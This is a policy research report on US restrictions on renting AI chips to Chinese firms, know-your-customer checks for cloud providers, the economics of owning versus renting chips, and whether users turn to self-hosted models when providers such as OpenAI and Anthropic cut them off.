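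Chinese companies were meanwhile trying to reserve chip capacity, fearing that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would lead Washington to impose new restrictions. The scandal concerned his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of passing chips to China. According to three unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), one major Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to secure chips abroad, some companies had contacted data centers about reservations, and smaller AI labs were considering it.

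None of the three people described a signed contract, so the rush may have added little capacity. Signing early would not have protected a customer for long, because the 90-day deadline also applies to services that began before the rule. On the same day, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule was nearly ready. The Bureau of Industry and Security released it four days later.

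### How sellers and data centers responded

Some companies that sell Nvidia chips now go further than the rule requires, according to a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter and relayed by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. They reportedly told neoclouds, firms that specialize in renting out AI chips, that they would not supply any chips if even part of the capacity would go to Chinese companies. A neocloud could legally rent 757 H100s to a Chinese customer, but it might then get no more chips.

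This is what criminologists call diffusion of benefits, in which a rule also deters people just outside its limits. Sellers also lose little at the moment by turning away legal customers. Faisal notes that demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeds supply, so a seller that refuses one neocloud can quickly find another. If chips became plentiful, refusing a legal customer would mean losing the sale, and sellers might go back to refusing only the customers the law bars.

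Nvidia has also begun to collect the information it would need to enforce such a policy. Faisal, citing a report in The Information, writes that neoclouds must now tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates chips to them. A cloud provider can lie about its customers, but doing so could jeopardize its chip supply, since Nvidia decides whether it gets more.

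Data centers in Asia are looking for new customers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Liquid Compute as saying that they are "trying to broker it into the US". The rental price of a B300 fell by about 7% in a month, while rents inside China rose by nearly 10% over a slightly different period. We would expect this if Chinese customers were finding it harder to rent abroad. But more than half of the month in which the B300 price fell came before BIS published the rule, so other causes must account for some of the fall.

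Other owners are selling their hardware. Thousands of B300s have come up for sale since the rule took effect, many originally meant for data centers that would serve Chinese firms. Some could still end up in China, where Ferreira found sellers asking up to six times the American price in late November. A Malaysian company that can no longer rent its servers to a Chinese customer now has a strong reason to sell them to a smuggler. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) mentions a vendor in Shenzhen who says he also sells to Russians and Iranians.

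Selling such a server to China has been illegal since Nvidia introduced it, and the new rule also requires a license for many transfers within Malaysia. A rule on renting may still push some activity back to the chip layer. That activity is harder to detect because Chinese firms keep the computing power of each server moved this way, but the server is no longer in a data center where an auditor could have found it.

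### Rentals that remain possible

The limit of 12 million TPP applies to a single data center or a linked group, so a Chinese firm could rent slightly less than that in many places. At 757 H100s per rental, replacing the million H100-equivalents (H100e) that ChinaTalk estimated would take about 1,320 rentals. Small rentals therefore cannot replace all the computing power the rule could take away, but a start-up that needs 3,000 H100s could rent them from four or five unconnected operators.

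To train one model on all its rented clusters, a firm would have to connect them, which might turn them into "linked data centers". It could run a finished model without connecting them, because each cluster can serve its own users separately. The threshold therefore restricts training more than it restricts everyday use.

Operators also need to know whose computing power counts towards the limit. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If the limit applies to each customer separately, ten Chinese start-ups could each rent 750 H100s in the same building, but if BIS adds them together, the total would be about ten times the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the threshold and how usage is added up in their comments, which BIS is accepting until January 19, 2027. It also suggests that operators with several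 sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

Outside the five listed countries, the rule depends more on what the seller knows. Much of Tencent's largest known rental is in Japan and Australia, where the destination control does not apply. If a Japanese operator says its customers are all Japanese, the chips can arrive without a license application, and BIS may never review the sale. In Malaysia, BIS would get an application from a local operator whatever the operator said about its customers, and could ask about them before the chips left the factory.

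To discourage operators from moving to an unlisted country, the US Bureau of Industry and Security uses the rule to threaten countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. The threat gives potential host governments a reason to watch their data centers, but it also turns a US rule on chips into a trade dispute.

Chips that are already installed are a harder problem. A seller can simply refuse to ship new chips, but an operator that has bought its servers and signed a five-year contract would have to give up income and might have to compensate its Chinese customer. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", so an operator could fight the rule instead. Other installed chips belong to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries. In May, BIS told data centers that they could keep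 using such chips until further notice if they otherwise followed the rules. A data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to its Chinese parent now appears to need a license.

### Why rentals inside the United States need a new law

A Chinese firm could also rent chips in Texas. The new controls apply only when somebody exports a chip, ships it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country, so they do not cover chips that an American cloud provider buys and installs in the United States. The Chinese customer receives only a service, which BIS still does not generally count as an export.

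In January 2025, BIS tried to get American cloud providers to look more closely at customers that are American subsidiaries of foreign companies. Faegre Drinker describes a "red flag" for providers that train an advanced model for such a subsidiary and then hand over the weights. That guidance came with the AI Diffusion Rule's export control on model weights. In November 2026, BIS removed that control along with most of the rule, so it now has less power over a model that a Chinese firm trains in America and takes home.

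The new rule could even free up capacity in the United States for Chinese firms. If an American start-up rents the Malaysian chips that a Chinese firm had to give up, instead of chips in Texas, the Chinese firm could rent the Texas chips. Both firms would have as much computing power as before without breaking the rule. American providers may refuse Chinese customers, however, because they fear bad publicity or expect Congress to act.

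The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, is the main attempt to close this gap. According to Latham & Watkins, it would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items covered by the export rules. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, regardless of where the chip was or whether anyone had shipped it.

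The bill has support from both parties in the Senate. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as the sponsors and cosponsors of the Senate version, S. 3519. The bill still needs to pass the Senate and get the president's signature, and no Senate vote had been reported by early December 2026.

The bill's definitions are broad. The export rules cover nearly all American-made goods and software, and a "foreign person" could be a Canadian hospital as well as a Chinese AI lab, so Congress would be relying on BIS to use only a small part of the power the bill gives it. But the definitions may also be too narrow for their main purpose. Existing export law does not treat a company organized in the United States as a foreign person, even if its parent is Chinese. ByteDance has AI teams in San Jose and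 Seattle, and an American subsidiary could perhaps rent chips for them without "remote access" by a foreign person, at least until someone in China logged in.

The bill would also create work for companies that have never dealt with export controls. Mondaq says cloud providers would need to verify their customers and document individual transactions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* likewise expects that implementing the bill would require more know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, a think-tank article about an earlier version of the bill, accepts that it would probably slow foreign adversaries but argues that it would also limit US innovation.

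Passing the bill would not stop any rentals by itself, because BIS would still have to write a rule. BIS first asked the public about rentals in October 2023 and took three years to restrict them abroad.

### Should Washington close the route at all?

Restricting rentals has costs that a count of chips does not include, and some of them could make the policy less effective over time.

A cloud provider's records show who is renting and roughly how large a training run is, so Washington loses a possible source of information about what Chinese labs are doing if the customer turns to smuggled or Chinese chips instead. But the American government does not seem to collect much of that information. No general rule makes cloud providers report their Chinese customers, and the four major American providers would not give ChinaTalk's analyst a figure. An Indonesian telecoms company has even less reason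 to inform Washington. A license requirement could produce better information than an unregulated market, because an applicant has to name its customer, but only if BIS approved enough applications to make applying worthwhile.

Cutting off access may also give up leverage that Washington can use only once. While Chinese firms depend on rented American chips, Washington can threaten to take them away, and it could save that threat for a crisis over Taiwan or a training run that seemed especially dangerous. After the cutoff, the firms reorganize and the threat loses its force. But the firms also use the chips while Washington waits, so holding the threat back for three years would have given them three years to train models. Case-by-case licensing lets BIS keep some of its leverage, since it can approve a rental this year and refuse to renew it next year. Chinese firms know that BIS can do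 this, and after the repeated changes since 2022 they would be unwise to depend on an American license for long.

The rule's most serious long-term drawback may be that it helps Chinese chip makers. ByteDance and Alibaba buy fewer Huawei chips when they can rent Nvidia's in Malaysia, so stopping those rentals helps Huawei find customers. Nvidia made a similar point when reporters asked about its own restrictions, saying that America cannot win the AI race "unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide". In the short run, Huawei cannot supply many more chips because SMIC, which makes them, was already running close to full capacity, so extra orders would mostly add to its backlog. Over several years, those orders could pay for new factories, and the rule would then have strengthened the chip supply that Washington can control least. Beijing is already pushing its companies towards domestic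 chips, so some of this would happen without the rule.

American policy is also inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that selling H200s to China increases the number of high-end chips available there and so helps Chinese companies develop better models. The US might have a reason to license H200s for Shanghai while restricting Chinese firms from renting B200s in Johor, such as keeping those firms a generation behind. But it cannot easily claim that all advanced computing power is too dangerous for Chinese firms to have.

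Under the rule, Singapore, Thailand and the three other listed countries now need American permission for many of their own data centers, including ones with no Chinese customers. For these countries, the exemption for companies with US headquarters makes this worse, because an American cloud company in Kuala Lumpur can get chips more easily than its Malaysian competitor. China has threatened countermeasures. But the rule is much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted about 120 countries. The 7% fall in B300 rents also suggests that most operators can still find customers at a tolerable price, though this does little to help a company that built a data center for one Chinese client.

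Finally, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may not be able to enforce the rule. It has to judge who owns the customers of data centers worldwide, and remote users never pass through customs. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly fooled inspectors with thousands of dummy servers, and a false customer name in a billing system would be easier to arrange. The rule's origin also raises doubts about how well BIS is prepared. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen that happen before.

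BIS has an advantage that police and bank regulators usually lack, because a single company, Nvidia, makes most of the chips in question. If Nvidia checks its customer lists and withholds chips from neoclouds that deceive it, BIS needs to supervise one seller closely instead of inspecting hundreds of data centers. But Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, and it reported no sign of diversion at Megaspeed even though it could not find tens of thousands of the processors Megaspeed had imported.

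## Would customer checks at cloud providers lead customers to buy chips or go to other providers?

Identity checks alone would probably cause few large AI customers to leave their cloud provider, because buying chips or changing providers costs them far more than proving who they are. Small customers could leave more easily, and a customer with something to hide might find it easiest to stay under another name. Most of this is prediction. The United States proposed general know-your-customer (KYC) checks for cloud providers in January 2024 but has not put them into force, so nobody has been able to measure how many customers would leave because of them.

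### The proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) mainly targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move on to others. It covered American companies that rent out computing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software ("infrastructure as a service").

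American cloud providers would have had to collect a name, address, phone number, email address, payment details and IP address from everyone who opened an account. They would also have had to verify the identity of each foreign customer and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duties. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Secretary could have restricted or banned accounts from a country with many abusers.

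The proposed identity checks had no minimum size, so they covered even free trials. But the proposal left out American providers' foreign subsidiaries, so a German company might have avoided the checks by signing with a provider's Irish subsidiary, unless that subsidiary counted as a reseller of its parent's service.

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024, and the proposal has apparently not advanced since. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in another policy database, gives its status as "processing consultation" and lists no step after the close of comments.

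The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still finalize the identity checks it proposed. The proposed reports on AI training lost their legal basis when the presidential order of October 2023 was revoked, but the identity checks rest on a presidential order of January 2021. That order relies on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which the president extended in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

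### What cloud companies predicted

Amazon Web Services warned that the Commerce Department's proposed rule could drive customers to foreign providers and to "less secure on-premises infrastructure", meaning computers that customers buy and run on their own sites (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*).

Other commenters focused on foreign competitors. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, expected the biggest losses among business customers, who would have to disclose their owners and keep that information current. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the checks would help Chinese cloud companies, which he accused of selling below cost in emerging markets. He also feared losses in Europe, where some governments already wanted to replace American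 clouds with local ones. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), by the Washington think tank ITIF, also predicted that the checks would make American providers less competitive. CCIA (2024), a trade group that includes major cloud providers, mentioned competitiveness only in general terms and said more about privacy, cost and evasion.

These predictions rest on little evidence. Voci argues from trends in European policy, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition argues from the cost of checks. Neither cites a count of customers lost to similar rules elsewhere. Amazon and the business groups also had an interest in predicting harm, because they or their members would have had to carry out the checks.

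Their strongest figures are about cost. BIS estimated that a check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, and that the whole rule would cost the industry between $0.3 million and $172 million a year. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey of banks that found a single customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews, and a bank's review of a corporate client is probably more thorough than what BIS had in mind. Still, BIS's high estimate implies about 1.8 million checks a year, which would cost about $72 million at $39 each and about $920 million at $500 each, the bottom of the banks' range.

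The Coalition also thought that BIS had greatly underestimated the number of checks. BIS assumed that each provider opens 100 to 1,000 affected accounts a year, but there are nearly 200 million live websites, and many of their owners rent space from an American company. One member estimated that a small provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a system for checking customers.

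These objections are more convincing for ordinary web services than for AI computing. Someone who rents space for a blog spends little and can move it to a foreign host in an afternoon. A customer who wants a thousand Blackwell chips has to find a provider that owns them, and foreign providers now face questions about their customers, both from Nvidia and under the November 2026 rule. A foreign provider that has the best chips and asks its customers no questions is therefore probably harder to find than when the industry wrote its comments.

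### Checking only the largest customers

Before BIS published its plan, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a narrower check in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). It would apply only above a threshold of computing power, set high enough to cover only the developers of the most advanced models. The checks would give customers below the threshold no reason to leave. Egan and Heim preferred this to relying only on chip controls because a cloud provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and can suspend access at any time, whereas a seller cannot take back a chip.

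If only American providers ran checks, a developer above the threshold could rent from a competitor abroad. Egan and Heim did not assume that all the largest customers would stay with American providers, and they urged the US government to bring other governments into the scheme so that it would keep working in the long term.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) went further, proposing that cloud providers secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. The biggest threat to this plan is that customers could split a large job among several providers and look like a small customer to each. A later section discusses whether providers could prevent this by sharing records.

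A threshold that limits checks to very large customers answers much of the industry's complaint about cost, because a provider with a hundred such customers needs only a hundred reviews. It does less to address privacy concerns, because these customers have the most valuable secrets. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, note in *Position* that critics consider know-your-customer checks in the cloud incompatible with privacy rules. They also discuss software that would look for signs of misuse in what customers run, or for unusual patterns in their use of computing power. A company might readily give its owners' names but refuse to let a provider inspect its work, so this monitoring would give customers a stronger reason to leave than an identity check would. Goemans and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet investigated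 in depth whether cloud-level governance is commercially, technically and legally feasible.

### Renting or buying at current prices

A customer that wants to avoid cloud providers altogether has to own its chips. At the American prices given earlier, renting eight B300s around the clock costs about $504,000 a year ($7.19 an hour per chip), and buying a server with eight of them costs about $550,000.

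The owner has other costs too, for which we can use round assumptions:

- The server lasts four years and is then worth nothing, so it loses $137,500 of value a year. Interest at 10% on the average amount still tied up adds $27,500.
- Electricity costs $20,000 a year, for 18 kilowatts including cooling at about 13 cents a kilowatt-hour.
- Space in a data center costs $25,000 a year, and repairs and networking another $20,000.
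- An engineer costs $200,000 a year. The small user needs half of one, the medium user four and the frontier-scale user 200.

| | Small user | Medium user | Frontier-scale user |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 chips | 8 | 256 | 100,000 |
| Price of the servers | $0.55 million | $17.6 million | $6.9 billion |
| Servers and interest, per year | $165,000 | $5.3 million | $2.06 billion |
| Power, space and repairs, per year | $65,000 | $2.1 million | $0.81 billion |
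| Staff, per year | $100,000 | $0.8 million | $0.04 billion |
| Total cost of owning, per year | $330,000 | $8.2 million | $2.9 billion |
| Renting around the clock, per year | $504,000 | $16.1 million | $6.3 billion |
| Usage at which owning pays | 65% | 51% | 46% |

The last row is the cost of owning divided by the cost of renting around the clock. The small user saves money by owning only if it would otherwise rent the chips for more than 65% of all hours. The larger users break even at a lower share because they spread their staff costs over more servers.

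The result depends heavily on the rent. If a B300 rented for $3.64 an hour, the medium user would have to run its chips every hour of the year to break even. Large customers with long contracts pay much less than the hourly price. Tencent's reported contract works out at about $3.10 an hour for a B200, and the operator paid about $54,400 per chip. At that price, and on the assumptions above, owning the chips would have cost Tencent about $2.80 an hour before staff, a saving of only about a tenth.

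Buying servers also takes longer to arrange than renting them. A small user may get a server within weeks if a dealer has one in stock. A medium user could need months to find space, power and 32 servers while demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply. The frontier-scale user needs 225 megawatts, at 18 kilowatts per server, and a site of that size usually takes more than a year to build. A customer that wants to train a model next month has to rent, whatever the annual totals are.

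### Who could leave

An identity check hardly changes these figures for customers who rent a lot. If a provider passed on the full $4,500 cost of the most expensive bank review, the medium user's break-even point would move by 0.03 percentage points, so almost no company of that size would buy chips to avoid the fee. A 210-day review would give these companies a stronger reason to buy than the fee would, because they might get their own servers running in that time.

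Medium-sized cloud customers are the most able to leave. They can afford the hardware, and they save money by owning chips if they use them more than half the time. Many companies in this position had a reason to buy before anyone proposed checks, so the rule would displace only those near the break-even point or those with a strong wish for secrecy.

Most small users could not switch to their own chips so cheaply. A start-up that rents a server for ten weeks a year (19% of the time) to adapt models pays about $97,000, less than a third of the cost of owning one, so it would do better to find another provider than to buy. Someone with more modest needs could buy one or two gaming cards in a shop, which is enough to run or adapt a small model but not to train a large one.

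A frontier-scale developer can afford to build its own data centers, but it would gain little from avoiding an identity check, because a provider that signs a contract worth billions of dollars already knows its customer. The developer might still object to the government seeing how it uses the chips, and that could influence where it puts its next data center.

Some customers can evade the check and stay in the cloud. CCIA expected abusers to use stolen identities and disguised internet addresses. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quotes a presidential advisory committee's warning that "the identity-fraud market would expand". A stolen identity might be enough for a small account, but a customer spending millions of dollars needs a company that can sign contracts and pay bills.

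The Chinese developer that flew its data to Malaysia in suitcases met this need by registering a new firm there. It neither bought chips nor left its provider. This is one of the few observed responses to customer checks in AI computing, but it is a single case, and the developer was trying to get around export controls, so it does not show how ordinary customers would respond. Still, registering a company costs so little compared with a cluster that other determined customers would probably do the same. Checks on ownership, like those in the 2024 proposal, would make this harder, though the developer had also put an offshore holding company above the new firm.

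### When a buyer comes back into view

A customer that leaves the cloud to avoid questions may be asked them again when it buys chips. The frontier-scale user in the table needs 12,500 servers. Few sellers could supply that many, and Nvidia would almost certainly know where the servers were going. Lenders would ask about the project, and an electricity company would have to connect a site that draws as much power as a small city.

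Many foreign customers that bought their own chips would also face a government check. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored license requirements for advanced chips going to country groups D:1 and D:4, which include Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, in addition to the arms-embargoed countries. A Vietnamese company that left an American cloud provider to avoid an identity check would need an American export license for its own chips, which involves a more demanding review. Chinese companies need a license for these chips anywhere in the world.

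Officials can see much less about chip purchases by buyers in the United States and in countries such as Norway, where the destination alone does not trigger a license requirement. The seller of a large cluster will know the buyer, but an American seller has no general duty to tell the government about a domestic sale. Officials would have to ask the companies involved for the information.

A small purchase can go unnoticed, because a buyer can get one server from a reseller or second-hand, and nobody keeps a public record of who owns it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes closing this gap with a worldwide registry of chips, identity checks on buyers and checks on where the chips are after the sale. The aim is to let governments halt very large training runs, and a single unregistered server hardly matters for those. A hundred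 buyers acting for one customer would matter more, but a registry might reveal them if it recorded the real owner.

### The checks attached to H200 sales

The United States already includes checks on cloud users in one of its chip licensing policies. When the Bureau of Industry and Security began considering licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026, it made the exporter responsible for finding out who would use the chips remotely.

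To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must obtain a description of the Chinese recipient's know-your-customer procedures and send it to BIS. The procedures must exclude military users and companies on certain American blacklists. The exporter must also list the intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. If the recipient rents out the chips, it needs BIS's approval to give the weights of a model trained on them to any user not listed in the application.

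For a Chinese cloud company, the list could include nearly all the customers it expects to use the chips. BIS gets these names before it decides whether the chips can leave the United States. These terms are stricter than the 2024 proposal, under which American providers would have kept most customer records themselves and reported only certain AI training to the government.

The policy also covers both legal ways of using an H200 in China, renting and buying. A company that does not want to appear on a cloud provider's list could try to buy its own H200s, but the license application would then name it as the recipient. To avoid BIS, it has to use other chips, such as Huawei's, or smuggled ones. That was easy in the policy's first months, since ByteDance and Tencent had received only about 20,000 H200s between them by the summer of 2026.

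It is harder to tell whether the screening works. BIS says it will routinely confirm the exporter's statements, but a Chinese company does the screening, in data centers that American officials cannot freely inspect. If BIS discovers a forbidden user, it can refuse further licenses but cannot easily get the chips back. The threat of refusal matters less to a recipient that has less interest in buying more H200s, and Beijing has been discouraging its companies from buying them. The H200 policy shows that a government can attach cloud checks to a chip sale. But neither BIS nor the recipients appear to have published how many users the checks have turned away, so the policy does not yet show how customers respond to them.

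## Who moves to self-hosted models when model providers restrict use?

Self-hosting seems to be a less common response when a model provider cuts users off. When OpenAI blocked access from China in 2024, Chinese companies rushed to offer OpenAI's customers another hosted model. People banned for harmful uses mostly seem to look for another account, and those who run their own models often had them before any ban. The evidence is incomplete because a provider can't see what users do after they leave.

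### What a provider can see and stop

A model provider sees much more of its customers' activity than a cloud provider does. It receives every question in readable form and produces every answer, so it can directly judge how customers use the model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company handles misuse of its Claude models, describes a team that looks for suspicious activity, investigates it, tries to identify who is behind it, and bans the accounts. Providers also filter content and limit each customer's usage.

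These controls don't apply to a self-hosted model, because it does not run on the provider's computers. The license may forbid certain uses, but the developer has no account to close and receives no record of the questions. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but this training offers limited protection. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

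Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access through an API, so customers can use these models without self-hosting them. These companies can monitor customers and refuse to serve them, much as OpenAI can.

| How the user runs the model | Who can read the questions | Who can stop the use |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through the developer's API | The developer | The developer |
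| Open-weight model through another company's API | That company | That company |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | Normally only the user | The cloud provider, by ending the rental |
| Open-weight model on the user's own chips | Only the user | No company |

When a customer self-hosts a model on rented chips, the cloud provider can see the customer's account but not what the customer runs. Goemans and colleagues think that checking what such customers run might require advances in confidential computing, a set of techniques for processing data without exposing it to the machine's owner.

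### What self-hosting costs

The hardware a self-hoster needs depends mainly on the model's size. A model's parameters are the numbers that make up its weights. The memory they take, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 14 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes 7 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has a trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take 500 gigabytes, which requires a server with several data-center chips.

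At the American prices given earlier, a server with eight B300s costs about $550,000 to buy, or $504,000 a year to rent continuously. A firm that spends $50,000 a year on an API would pay about ten times as much to rent the server, which would be idle most of the time. A firm with a heavy, steady workload could save money by switching, but it might have switched even without a restriction.

Running a small model takes little skill, because free programs such as Ollama download it and start it on an ordinary computer. But serving a very large model to many users takes engineers who can spread it across several chips and keep it running. Half an engineer's time would add about $100,000 a year to the cost, under the earlier assumptions.

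Most self-hosters whose servers are visible from the internet have chosen models that are cheap to run. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey by two security companies of servers running Ollama, found models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on 26% of the servers, the largest share of any size band. The next most common sizes were smaller. About 72% of the compressed and uncompressed formats it recorded used 4-bit numbers, which save memory but reduce quality somewhat.

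The loss of capability therefore depends on what the user can afford. By late 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike saying open-weight models are "getting almost as good as frontier models". He has an interest in making the threat sound serious, since his company sells protection against it. But CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also reports that researchers see China's open-weight models closing the gap with the United States. Someone who moves from a leading closed model to a 14-billion-parameter model on a gaming card loses far more than a few months of progress.

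Users can make up part of the gap between open-weight and closed models by having the model generate more text for each question. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by generating roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. They expect this to make open-weight models more attractive to malicious users, who would no longer need to get around a closed model's safeguards. Self-hosters have to pay for the computing power needed to generate the extra text.

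### OpenAI's withdrawal from China

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, and the Chinese government blocked the app, but Chinese developers could still build products on OpenAI's models through the API. In June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers that it would block API traffic from unsupported regions starting July 9. Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap* reports that OpenAI supported 188 countries and regions at the time, not including China. No government had required the block, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, and OpenAI gave no specific reason. It told Reuters only that it was "taking additional steps" against traffic from places it did not support, as quoted in Lin's *OpenAI terminates API service to China*.

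Chinese competitors responded almost at once. Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer, was the first to react, with what it called a "special house-moving plan", according to the South China Morning Post. Within about a day, nearly ten others besides Alibaba had announced offers, including Baidu, iFlytek and Moonshot. The offers were generous:

- Zhipu gave developers 150 million free tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge. Xueqiu, a Chinese investors' site, adds that customers with heavy usage could get as many free tokens as they had been using at OpenAI.
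- Baidu offered 50 million free tokens and help with the move, and Tencent gave new users 100 million until the end of July, according to the Daily Mirror's *Chinese developers scramble as OpenAI blocks access in China*.
- Alibaba offered 22 million free tokens and charged 0.004 yuan per 1,000 tokens for its Qwen-plus model, which it described as a fifth of GPT-4's price.
- SiliconFlow, a company that hosts other developers' models, made many of them free, as reported in Pandaily's *OpenAI Cuts Off API Supply to China*.

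All of these offers were for models that somebody else would run. A developer who accepted one changed a few lines of code to switch to a new provider, which could monitor and ban the developer just as OpenAI could. So the activity moved between companies and countries but stayed at the model-access layer. OpenAI and the American government could no longer see it, but a Chinese company, and potentially the Chinese government, now could.

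Some customers may have kept using OpenAI's models. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted people in the industry who expected most companies either to switch to Chinese models or to buy OpenAI's services from Microsoft or another provider outside China. They also expected most Chinese companies to suffer little. If they were right about Microsoft, companies could still legally use the same models despite OpenAI's block.

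We cannot calculate a leakage rate from this episode because the reports describe what sellers offered and what insiders expected, but not how many developers left OpenAI or where they went. Some developers would probably have switched anyway, since Qwen-plus cost far less than OpenAI's model (Caixin Global, 2024). But the two-week deadline to find a replacement suggests that the block at least hurried them.

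The block may have had a larger effect over several years. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ links the absence of American chatbots to the growth of models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Former OpenAI customers gave those companies revenue and feedback, and Alibaba publishes many of its models with open weights. If the block helped pay for better open-weight models, it made self-hosting more attractive to users everywhere, including those no provider had turned away. Chinese developers already had strong support at home before July 2024, so the block probably accounts for only a small part of that effect.

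### Anthropic's rule on ownership

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate. Its terms had long excluded users in China, but Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese companies had kept their access, for example through subsidiaries in other countries. The new rule bars companies controlled from an unsupported region, including any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there. The American chip rule of 2023 covers Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries in much the same way.

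Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force these companies to share data or help intelligence services. It also feared that the companies would use Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which the next section discusses.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled firms from using Claude. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, although OpenAI had blocked API traffic from China a year earlier. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) more precisely called it the first time a major American AI company had publicly barred customers because of their owners. If no other American provider had such a rule, a Chinese-owned start-up in Singapore that lost Claude could buy a similar model from one of Anthropic's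 competitors, so it had little reason to take on the cost of self-hosting.

At the largest firms, employees who could no longer use Claude could use their company's own model instead. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect. All three develop their own models and run them on chips they own or rent. This is technically self-hosting, but the companies had built these models long before the rule.

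TRT World reported that the rule could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. This is the closest we have to a figure for how much activity a provider's restriction removed, and it suggests that Chinese-owned firms used Claude heavily. To estimate leakage, we would also need to know how much these firms spent on other models because of the rule, which nobody seems to have published.

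Other users in China kept using Claude. RTÉ reported in 2025 that some people there reached American chatbots through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, describes many users who appeared to be in China, including people linked to police, state security offices and military research institutes. Iranian propaganda institutions had registered accounts too, although access from Iran was also blocked. Determined users apparently found it easier to disguise their location than to replace Claude.

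One group in the report sold cheap "Claude" access to people who thought they had found a way around the restrictions, but secretly sent their questions to a different model and stole their account details. Counts of resold access could therefore overstate how many users kept the model they wanted.

### People banned for harmful uses

Country bans mostly affect users with ordinary purposes, who can openly switch to another provider. Most large providers also prohibit running scams and spying on dissidents, but the evidence only partly supports the idea that people who do these things turn to self-hosting most often.

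Anthropic's report describes cases from seven areas of misuse, including hacking, influence campaigns and surveillance. At least two of the users Anthropic banned already ran their own models. A consultant in Mali used Claude to write software for a national surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. The finished system ran entirely on local hardware with local models. Anthropic banned the consultant's account but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the system already in use.

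The other, a researcher in China with apparent links to military institutes, used Claude to build about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defenses. The researcher also connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network.

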